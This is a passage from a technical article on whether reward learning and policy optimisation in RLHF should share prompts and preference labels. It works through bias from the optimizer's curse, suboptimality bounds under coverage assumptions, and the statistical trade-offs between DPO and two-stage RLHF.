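# Sample splitting and data reuse between reward learning and policy optimisation in RLHF

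## The two training stages and the data they can share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It usually starts from a model already trained on written demonstrations and has two stages. In reward learning, people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to the results. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In policy optimisation, developers train the language model to write responses that score well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 this way. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

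Reward learning and policy optimisation both use prompts, and they could use the same ones. Whether they should is a statistical question, because the reward model's errors depend on the data it was trained on, and policy optimisation moves the language model towards whatever scores high, including outputs the reward model overrates. A developer who sets data aside for the second stage may get cleaner guarantees but a worse reward model. How bad that trade is depends on what the two stages share, since "data" covers several things, some far more expensive than others.

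### Fitting the reward model

The unit of reward learning is the comparison: a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label that records which one a person preferred. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. Labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' own trained labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. So the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, treats a label as the outcome of a weighted coin:

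$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, which nobody observes. If two responses have equal reward, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. If their rewards differ by 1, the labeller has a 73% chance of preferring the better response, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95%.

Given $n$ comparisons, developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable:

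$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. For language models, the usual practice is to replace a pretrained network's output layer with one that returns a single number, then train the whole network on the same likelihood.

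The likelihood of the comparisons depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

### From scores to a policy

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Policy optimisation looks for the policy with the highest expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model the stage started from:

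$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of the log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out the derivation, which is short. Define

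$$\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Substitute this into the objective, and for a single prompt it becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r})$. The leading term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum sits exactly at $\pi = \pi_{\hat r}$. The best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponentiated reward. (The arbitrary shift $c(x)$ multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ alike and drops out, so the missing zero point does no harm.)

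The exponential can greatly amplify errors in the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a case study on text summarisation, lists a default $\beta$ of 0.05. At that setting, if the reward model overrates one response by 0.5, the exact solution multiplies that response's odds relative to an equally good one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Developers do not compute the exact solution for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, note that this makes exact sampling infeasible when a response is a long string of tokens. Developers approximate the solution, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy slightly towards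 those that scored well. Theorists can instead assume a planning oracle, which returns the optimal policy for any reward model at every prompt. In both cases, the quantity of interest is the suboptimality gap, the difference in true value between the best policy and the learned one. Cho and Sun include the KL penalty in both policies' values.

### What each stage uses up

Reward learning needs prompts, pairs of responses and labels. Policy optimisation needs prompts and rollouts, which are responses the policy produces during training. It needs no labels because the reward model scores the rollouts. Prompts are often available in usage logs and rollouts take computing time, but labels require human work.

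InstructGPT needed human labels for reward learning but not for policy optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,000 prompts with labellers' rankings, and ran PPO on 31,000 prompts "without any human labels", all from users of OpenAI's API. A developer can therefore use fresh prompts for policy optimisation without taking any labels from reward learning. Splitting a comparison dataset in half and giving one half to the policy stage discards that half's labels, so it makes sense mainly where suitable unlabelled prompts are scarce or where a proof requires the split.

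Cho and Sun rely on the same asymmetry for privacy. They add protective noise only while fitting the reward model and treat everything later as processing of its output, which causes no further privacy loss. This works because label information reaches the policy only through the reward model. Since they protect the prompts and responses as well as the labels, the policy stage must also get its prompts from outside the sensitive records.

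Published pipelines differ in whether the two stages share prompts, and neither choice is obviously a mistake. *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023) trains reward models on comparisons and takes 64,364 PPO training prompts from two other, general-purpose datasets. *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024) runs PPO on the same prompts used to train the corresponding reward model, 6,587 of them in its baseline.

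### Four kinds of reuse

Labels are the expensive kind of data. A pipeline reuses them when the labels that fitted the reward model also inform a later decision, such as the value of $\beta$ or when to stop training. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review of statistical methods for estimating causal effects, calls using one sample for two tasks like this "double-dipping" and warns of overfitting. Avoiding this reuse means buying more labels or fitting the reward model on fewer.

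Reusing only the prompts is milder and easier to avoid. The policy trains on prompts from the comparisons without using their labels again. The labels still matter because the reward model's errors on those prompts depend on the noise in their labels. Prompts can also recur within policy optimisation. *The N+ Implementation Details* cycles through 116,722 prompts about 8.56 times to reach a million rollouts, which raises a separate concern about how well a finite set of prompts represents all the prompts users will send.

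Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish offline responses, which come from a fixed dataset, from on-policy responses, which the current policy generates. On-policy responses are new, so sample splitting adds nothing there. However, they may differ greatly from the responses that trained the reward model, and theorists measure this difference with a coverage coefficient. Reusing responses can also cause overfitting within reward learning. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons, with every response appearing in several. When they shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons from each prompt in a single batch element prevented this.

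The last kind concerns evaluation. If a developer picks a policy by its score on a set of prompts and then reports that score, the same data are used for both selection and evaluation. The reward model is also reused if it both guides training and judges the final policy. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a new policy objective, discloses such reuse in its own experiment. The prompts for PPO-style training come from the dataset that trained the reward model, and the final result is the last score from that reward model during training. The paper contrasts this with larger pipelines that keep separate prompts for final evaluation and bring in independent judgements. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models in this second way, using human raters and prompts from customers who had contributed no training data.

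Three procedures for separating uses of the data recur in the literature. Sample splitting divides the data so that each stage uses a separate part. Batch splitting uses a fresh batch for each round of a repeated procedure. Cross-fitting divides the data into folds and scores each fold with a model fitted on the others, so that all the data serve both stages.

### Ten equal responses

A small example shows how reuse affects a reward score. One prompt has ten responses, each with a true reward of zero. The reward model scores each response with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so any single score is right on average. The response with the highest score is then selected.

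That score is too high by a predictable amount. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the expected excess for errors with a standard deviation of 1, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their table in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The excess is 0.56 with two alternatives, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. An error of 0.5 halves the last figure, so the winner's score exceeds its true reward by about 0.77 on average. The score is below the true reward only when all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 tries. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score of 0.77 predicts that labellers will prefer the winner 68% of the time to a response that the model correctly scores at zero, when the true rate is 50%.

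The equal rewards and the normal curve keep the arithmetic simple, but neither is essential. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several independent scores with the same distribution is too high on average whatever the shape of that distribution, provided the scores vary at all. For unequal rewards, let $i$ be the response with the highest score $s_i$ and $j$ the one with the highest true reward $r_j$. Then

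$$s_i - r_i \;\ge\; s_i - r_j \;\ge\; s_j - r_j,$$

and the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side cannot average less. Spreading the true rewards apart does shrink the excess, though less than people once thought. For three alternatives one standard deviation apart, the original paper gave 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, raised that to 0.54, against 0.85 when all three are equal. Positive correlation between the errors shrinks it too, and the errors of a real reward model surely correlate, since one set of parameters produces every score.

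Suppose the developer now gets a second estimate of the winning response's value, from a reward model whose errors are independent of the first one's. The second estimate's average error is zero because the choice of winner depended only on the first model's errors. This is the basic case for independent data. However, *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that choosing on one sample and valuing on another gives an unbiased estimate of the best available value when all the alternatives are equal, but an estimate that is too low on average whenever an inferior one might be chosen. The second estimate may therefore underestimate the value of the best available response, even though it is unbiased for the response that won.

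The second estimate also doesn't change which response was chosen. With three alternatives one standard deviation apart, the best one gets the highest score 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the developer is left with an inferior response, even though the second estimate of its value is correct on average. To choose better, the developer could score all ten responses twice and pick the one with the highest average. This reduces the standard deviation of the errors to about 0.35, but the winning average is again too high, by about 0.54, and no independent estimate remains to check it against.

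RLHF reweights a whole distribution instead of picking a single winner as in this example, so the effect grows gradually. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over a very large number of equally good responses, whose scores carry independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$, then the average rollout under the closed-form policy scores $s^2/\beta$ too high. With $s = 0.5$, the excess is 0.25 at $\beta = 1$ and 1 at $\beta = 0.25$. Where true rewards differ, optimising harder can eventually lower true quality while the score still rises, which is called over-optimisation. Fresh prompts do not remove this bias, because the reward model makes errors on them too. The second estimate has to come from new labels, and even then two reward models built on the same pretrained network may well share some mistakes.

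Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a similar effect outside RLHF. They had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small, reused set of test items. The final score on that set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Picking a rewrite on one half of the selection items and keeping it only if it also scored better on the other half did not lead to better choices than keeping whatever scored higher.

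## When one dataset can serve both stages

An inflated score does not by itself mean a bad policy. In the example with ten equal responses, the winner's score was too high by 0.77 on average, but picking it did no harm because every response was equally good. Most theoretical work on RLHF bounds how bad the policy can be, and much of it does so without splitting the data. These proofs bound the reward model's error for all policies at once, including whichever policy the developer ends up with.

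### Three parts of the suboptimality gap

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the value of a policy under the true reward $r$, KL penalty included, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for its value under the reward model. Let $\pi^*$ maximise the first and $\hat\pi$ the second. Adding and subtracting the two policies' values under the reward model splits the suboptimality gap into three parts:

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-\hat r]}_{\text{error on the best policy}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r]}_{\text{error on the learned policy}}.$$

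The KL penalties cancel in the two error terms because each term compares the same policy's value under the true and learned rewards. The optimisation term is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises the value under $\hat r$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual analysis as dropping the optimisation term and bounding the other two.

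Data reuse matters only for the reward model's error on the learned policy, because optimisation shifts that policy towards responses the reward model overrates. The best policy $\pi^*$ does not depend on the comparisons, so the error on it is ordinary estimation error. In the ten-response example, the three terms average 0, −0.77 and 0.77. Dropping the middle term gives a bound of 0.77 when the average gap is zero, so the bound is valid but can be very loose.

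### One error bound for every policy

The next step is to bound both error terms by something measurable on the reward model alone. Take its mean squared error over new prompts and responses from the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))^2\big].$$

A policy may favour responses that the reference policy rarely writes, and there the error can be larger. The coverage coefficient limits how much larger. Zhao and colleagues define it as the smallest $D$ for which any two reward functions under consideration, at any prompt and response, differ by at most $D$ times their root mean squared difference under the reference policy. If the true reward is among those functions, then for every policy $\pi$

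$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r]\big| \le D\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le 2D\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by probability ratios instead. If no response is more than $C$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the same bound with $\sqrt{C}$ in place of $D$. A coverage coefficient of $D = 3$ then corresponds to $C = 9$.

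This step is deterministic. Once a developer has fitted the reward model, its MSE is a fixed number, and the inequality holds for every policy at once, including one trained on the same prompts or even one chosen after reading every label. This works because the MSE is a population error, an average over all the prompts and responses that could have come up. The error on the training comparisons can't replace it, since a reward model can fit the noise in those labels.

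It remains to show that the population error is small, even though the reward model was itself chosen to fit the data. Chang and colleagues do this with a lemma about maximum likelihood. Suppose the developer picks from a finite class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that contains the true one, using $n$ comparisons of independent responses from the reference policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for all functions in the class simultaneously: the squared distance between a function's predicted label probabilities and the true ones, averaged over new pairs, is at most a constant over $n$, times

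$$\text{(log-likelihood of the truth)} - \text{(log-likelihood of the function)} + \log\frac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta}.$$

The fitted reward model has the highest likelihood in the class, so its difference of log-likelihoods is at most zero and only the last term remains. Converting probabilities back to rewards then gives an MSE on reward differences of order $\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$. The factor $\kappa$ reflects how flat the Bradley-Terry curve gets. When one response is far better than another, labellers nearly always agree, so the labels carry little information about how much better it is. $\kappa$ is about 5 if total rewards range from 0 to 1, about 22 if they range up to 3, and about 150 if they range up to 5.

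The term $\log|\mathcal R|$ accounts for choosing the reward model with the data. It comes from a bound that holds uniformly over reward functions, so choosing the policy with the same data adds no further term.

In practice, the $\log|\mathcal R|$ term is far too large for the lemma to yield a usable number. A reward model with 6 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{96\text{ billion}}$ settings, so $\log|\mathcal R|$ could reach about 67 billion, while InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues note that a covering number, which counts functions only up to a small tolerance, can replace $|\mathcal R|$, and the effective class is surely much smaller than the raw count. Still, the lemma is better read as a statement about how error shrinks with more labels. The step from MSE to policy is more reliable, because optimising on the same data adds no further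 term to the bound, however large the reward model's population error is.

### Comparisons identify only differences

The derivation so far is flawed because it ignores the reward's arbitrary zero point. If a fitted reward model were too high by 5 on every response to some prompt, the error on the best policy would be −5 and the error on the learned policy would be 5. These errors cancel, so they do the policy no harm, but the MSE on that prompt would still be at least 25.

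Chang and colleagues remove the problem by measuring both errors relative to the reference policy. They subtract $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r-\hat r]$ from the error on the best policy and add it to the error on the learned policy. The sum stays the same, and each term now contains only differences in reward, so a constant shift drops out of both:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r-\hat r]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r-\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r-\hat r]\big).$$

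The likelihood lemma controls these quantities. For preference data, Zhao and colleagues adjust the coverage coefficient similarly. They allow a separate shift $b(x)$ for each prompt and replace the mean squared difference with the variance of the difference across responses to the same prompt. From here on, MSE means the error after such a shift.

Subtracting a reference vector from the features can make an infinite coverage coefficient finite. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose feature vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison depends only on their difference, (0, 1), so the data carry no information about the weight on the first feature. If nothing is subtracted from the first response's features, its coverage coefficient grows without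 limit as regularisation vanishes, but subtracting the second response's features keeps it at most 1.

### The planning oracle

So far $\hat\pi$ has been the exact maximiser of the KL-regularised score. Zhao and colleagues assume that a planning oracle supplies it. They suggest that developers can approximate the oracle, for instance by rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each with a probability that depends on its score.

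With a planning oracle, the second stage uses no samples, so there is no data to split between the stages. The reward model and the reference policy determine the learned policy at every prompt, including prompts that no dataset contains. A theorem that assumes such an oracle shows that choosing the policy with a reward model fitted to the same labels adds no error of its own. It can't show that reusing prompts is harmless in PPO, because there the policy trains on a finite set of prompts.

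Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, come closer to practice. They also assume exact optimisation, but their policy maximises the average score over the prompts in the comparison dataset, so both stages run on the same prompts. (Averaging over a finite set of prompts brings in an error that the three-part decomposition leaves out.)

The policy stage in Chang and colleagues' theorem uses $N$ unlabelled responses from the reference policy and estimates, over $T$ rounds, how well the current policy would do if it continued from points partway through them. The resulting bound has separate terms for three errors: the reward error, which shrinks with the number of labelled comparisons; the error in estimating continuations, which shrinks with $N$; and the optimisation error, which shrinks with more rounds and a lighter KL penalty. More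 rounds and a lighter penalty also let the policy move further from the reference policy, which raises the coverage coefficient that multiplies the reward error. More optimisation can therefore make the overall bound worse even if the data stay the same.

Because the $N$ responses need no labels, they can greatly outnumber the comparisons. On a summarisation task, Chang and colleagues tested rollouts that start partway through existing texts. Over three training runs, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, against 62.3% for ordinary PPO. The partial texts came from a separate collection of human-written summaries, so the result supports reusing old responses in the policy stage, but the experiment did not reuse the comparisons themselves.

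### Pessimism and the limits of coverage

The bound $2D\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$ requires the data to cover both the learned policy and the best one well. Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the learned policy near the data. Zhu and colleagues show that this policy can fail badly when rewards are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. In one problem with four possible responses, the policy that always picks the highest-scoring response has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

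Their remedy is pessimism. They form a confidence set of all weights compatible with the comparisons, rather than trusting the fitted weights. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide elsewhere. They score each policy by its lowest average reward under any weights in the set, then choose the policy with the highest score.

The three-part decomposition also works with these lowest values in place of the reward model's. The optimisation term is still at most zero. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, the lowest value of the learned policy cannot exceed its true value, so the error on the learned policy is also at most zero. This leaves only the error on the best policy, so the comparisons need to cover only that policy. Zhu and colleagues obtain a gap of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. Their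 method uses the same comparisons to fit the weights, construct the confidence set and choose the policy.

They also prove a lower bound of the same order. For suitable features, every method has some problem on which its gap is at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. This includes methods that split the data, so splitting cannot improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Splitting would not fix the greedy policy's failure in the four-response problem either, because a second batch of comparisons from the same source would also barely cover any response that the first barely covers.

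Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence-set algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they present the KL penalty as a practical substitute with the same purpose. Chang and colleagues similarly object to the amount of computation that pessimistic methods require, and rely on the KL penalty instead. The penalty is cruder than a confidence set because it discourages every departure from the reference policy, even towards responses that the comparisons cover well.

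### How fast the gap shrinks

Nika and colleagues also find a root-$n$ rate. With linear rewards in $d_R$ dimensions and log-linear policies (softmax functions of a weighted sum of features), the statistical part of RLHF's gap is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. Because they measure true value without the KL penalty, the bound also has a part proportional to $\beta$, which more labels do not reduce.

Zhao and colleagues show that the KL penalty permits a faster rate. This is because the gap under the closed-form solution equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The log-probabilities of the two policies differ by the reward error divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. When the error is small, the KL divergence is about half the variance of that difference, so the gap is about the reward error's variance divided by $2\beta$. Halving the error therefore quarters the gap.

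In the earlier example of a very large number of equally good responses, the average rollout scored 0.25 too high at $\beta = 1$, but the loss in value was only 0.125. The entire loss was the KL penalty the policy incurred by fitting noise.

The general bound is the mean squared reward error under a policy between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$, divided by $\beta$. With the coverage coefficient, this is at most

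$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{D^2\,\mathrm{MSE}}{\beta}.$$

Since the MSE falls as $1/n$, a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, where the older analysis requires $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Coverage also matters less in Zhao and colleagues' full result. Apart from shared factors, it requires about $D^2/\beta^2 + 1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons, some of them on responses from an intermediate policy. With $D=3$, $\beta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 5,600, against 90,000 for $D^2/\varepsilon^2$. The shared factors are the log of the class's covering number and $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. These factors can be enormous, so only the ratio between the two figures means much.

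Despite its faster rate, the newer bound is looser than the older one when $\beta$ is small. With an MSE of 0.01 and a coverage coefficient of 3, the older bound is $2\times3\times0.1=0.60$ for any $\beta$. The newer one is $0.09/\beta$, which gives 0.09 at $\beta=1$ but 1.8 at $\beta=0.05$, the default in the summarisation case study mentioned earlier. With these numbers, the newer bound is tighter only when $\beta$ is above 0.15.

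Zhao and colleagues' lower bound has the same structure. For a target gap $\varepsilon$ below 1/256 and a KL penalty $\beta$ below 1/4, every algorithm has some problem on which it needs at least the smaller of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a constant and the log covering number. The $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ term is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta$, so a developer who uses a light KL penalty and can tolerate a moderate gap still faces the slower $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

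### What halving the labels costs

Suppose a developer splits the data anyway, giving half of the comparisons to the policy stage and ignoring their labels. The MSE then doubles, by the likelihood lemma. A bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ grows by a factor of 1.41, and one that shrinks as $1/n$ doubles. With an initial MSE of 0.01 and a coverage coefficient of 3, each error term rises from $3\times\sqrt{0.01}=0.30$ to $3\times\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.42$, so the bound on the gap rises from 0.60 to 0.85. At $\beta=1$, the newer bound rises from 0.09 to 0.18.

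| Analysis | Main assumptions | What the policy stage samples | Label-dependent part after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear reward, pessimistic policy, data cover the best policy | Nothing, as the prompt distribution is known | × 1.41 |
| Nika and colleagues, for RLHF | Linear reward, log-linear policy, exact optimisation | The comparisons' own prompts | × 1.41 |
| Chang and colleagues | Finite reward class containing the truth, data cover the best policy and policies near the reference | Unlabelled responses from the reference policy | × 1.41 |
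| Zhao and colleagues | True reward in the class, good coverage, small target gap | Nothing, given a planning oracle | × 2 |

Under these assumptions, the developer gains nothing by splitting the dataset. The bound already holds for a policy trained on the same data as the reward model, so making the two stages independent removes no term from it.

Halving the labels may increase the error less than the table suggests, because more labels do not remove every error. If half of the initial MSE came from a reward model too simple to express people's preferences, halving the labels would raise the MSE from 0.01 to 0.015, and each error term from 0.30 to 0.37. But the true reward would then lie outside the model class, and the theorems would not apply as stated.

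### Direct preference optimisation as full reuse

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes reuse to its limit by merging the stages. It turns the closed-form solution around to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels and the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the policy. The developer fits the policy to all the comparisons in one step, so there are no separate stages to split the data between.

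For DPO, Nika and colleagues derive a statistical error of order $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_P$ is the dimension of the policy's features. RLHF's error is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, so which method does better depends partly on $\beta$. With 100 dimensions for both, 10,000 comparisons and constants ignored, RLHF's error is 0.1, while DPO's is 0.01 at $\beta=1$, 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.2 at $\beta=0.05$. But a large $\beta$ raises the part of the gap that more labels cannot reduce. Nika and colleagues suggest a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO, at which its error also shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy can be described with fewer dimensions.

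### Does a reward model get more out of the same comparisons?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) finds that two-stage training with fresh rollouts often beats DPO in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. The paper also explains why this advantage is puzzling. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it holds about anything else. A reward model fitted to preference comparisons therefore contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and rollouts scored by that model add none.

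The premise is correct, but it doesn't rule out two stages doing better than one. The inequality limits what the best possible procedure can achieve, but it does not rank two actual procedures, either of which may waste information. For example, the average of 100 independent measurements of a length has a tenth of the standard error of the first measurement alone, though both estimates come from processing the same data. DPO could waste information in the same way.

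Two-stage training also has one source of new information, which is fresh prompts for the policy stage. The developer can learn from them what users ask, but not which answers people prefer.

The inequality is an argument against splitting. A policy trained on a split dataset is still a function of the full dataset, so splitting cannot add information about preferences. Its benefit must be something else, such as an independent check on the policy's score.

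Swamy and colleagues show that, without a reference policy, fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly if optimisation is exact and the reward functions available to RLHF are exactly those that the available policies can express through their log-probabilities. With a reference policy, the same holds for DPO if the available policies also include the optimal ones. These results hold for any number of comparisons and any coverage, so either route can have an advantage only when one of the conditions is violated.

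Their own explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. On many problems, a simple reward function is enough to identify a good answer, even though the policy that produces such answers is complicated. Reward learning finds the simple function, and policy optimisation then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They report evidence that several rival explanations, including better regularisation and a computational benefit of on-policy sampling, are not the full explanation, but they do not rule these out as contributing factors.

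Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare RLHF and DPO when the reward and policy classes differ. They first assume unlimited data. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy, RLHF is never worse than DPO and sometimes strictly better, because it learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy. If only the reward class is misspecified, DPO is never worse and sometimes strictly better. If both are misspecified, the two methods perform equally well when the classes match, and either may do better when one class is larger.

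Shi and colleagues construct a case where RLHF has an advantage when data is limited, even though the reward and policy classes both contain the truth. A response consists of two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a policy cannot, because the best probability for the first token also depends on which second tokens are likely to follow and how good those are. This dependence mixes the sparse reward with the reference policy and may bring in all $d$ features. They prove that DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted with a standard sparsity penalty has error at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

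The two rates favour the reward model only at some sample sizes. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, and ignoring constants and log factors, 10,000 comparisons give 0.059 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO. With 100,000 comparisons, the rates are 0.019 and 0.010, so the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the reward model. Searching directly for the best $k$ features achieves order $k\log d/n$, which is better than DPO's rate at every sample size, but it is computationally much harder. The construction also fixes the second token's parameters at their true values. The theorem proves that training a reward model can extract more information from the same comparisons, in a setting designed to favour that approach.

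An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model as a reward model and, separately, with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, which separately labels the better and the safer response. They then compared the learned reward with the one implied by the DPO policy. With fewer comparisons, reward learning did better than DPO on both kinds of label.

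In Chang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, that advantage nearly disappears. Their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred summary in 66.2% of test pairs, and DPO's implied reward did so in 65.9%. Yet PPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.6% for DPO's. The 52.6% figure comes from a DPO policy with fewer trainable parameters, whose implied reward was 66.1% accurate, so weaker ranking of the test pairs does not explain the ten-point difference. However, those pairs contain only summaries from the dataset, whereas the reward errors that affect a policy are those on summaries it writes itself. PPO also trained on prompts from the collection of human-written summaries, which DPO did not use, so part of its lead may come from the additional prompts.

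## What a finite set of prompts adds to the error

PPO trains the policy on a finite set of prompts, and the developer hopes that the result carries over to the other prompts users might send. Without the planning oracle, the analysis therefore needs another error term, the difference between a policy's average score on $n$ sampled prompts and its expected score over all prompts. Reuse matters because the standard way to bound this difference requires a reward model that doesn't depend on the sampled prompts.

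Leave the KL penalty aside for now and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward over all prompts, and $\hat V_r(\pi)$ for its average over the $n$ prompts in hand, with the expectation over responses still exact. The developer picks $\hat\pi$ from a class of policies $\Pi$ to maximise $\hat V_{\hat r}$, and $\pi^*$ is now the best policy in $\Pi$ under the true reward. Adding and subtracting terms as before gives

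$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \text{(reward errors)} + \big[V_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - \hat V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The reward errors are the same two as in the earlier decomposition. The bracketed terms are prompt errors, so a bound on the prompt error counts twice in the bound on the gap. Nika and colleagues train the policy on the prompts from the comparisons, and for this step they use a separate lemma that relates the gap on the sampled prompts to the expected gap.

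### What Hoeffding's inequality requires

Suppose the developer settles on a reward model and a policy before drawing any prompts. The policy's expected scores on the $n$ prompts are then independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from its expectation:

$$P\big(|\hat V_{\hat r}(\pi) - V_{\hat r}(\pi)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

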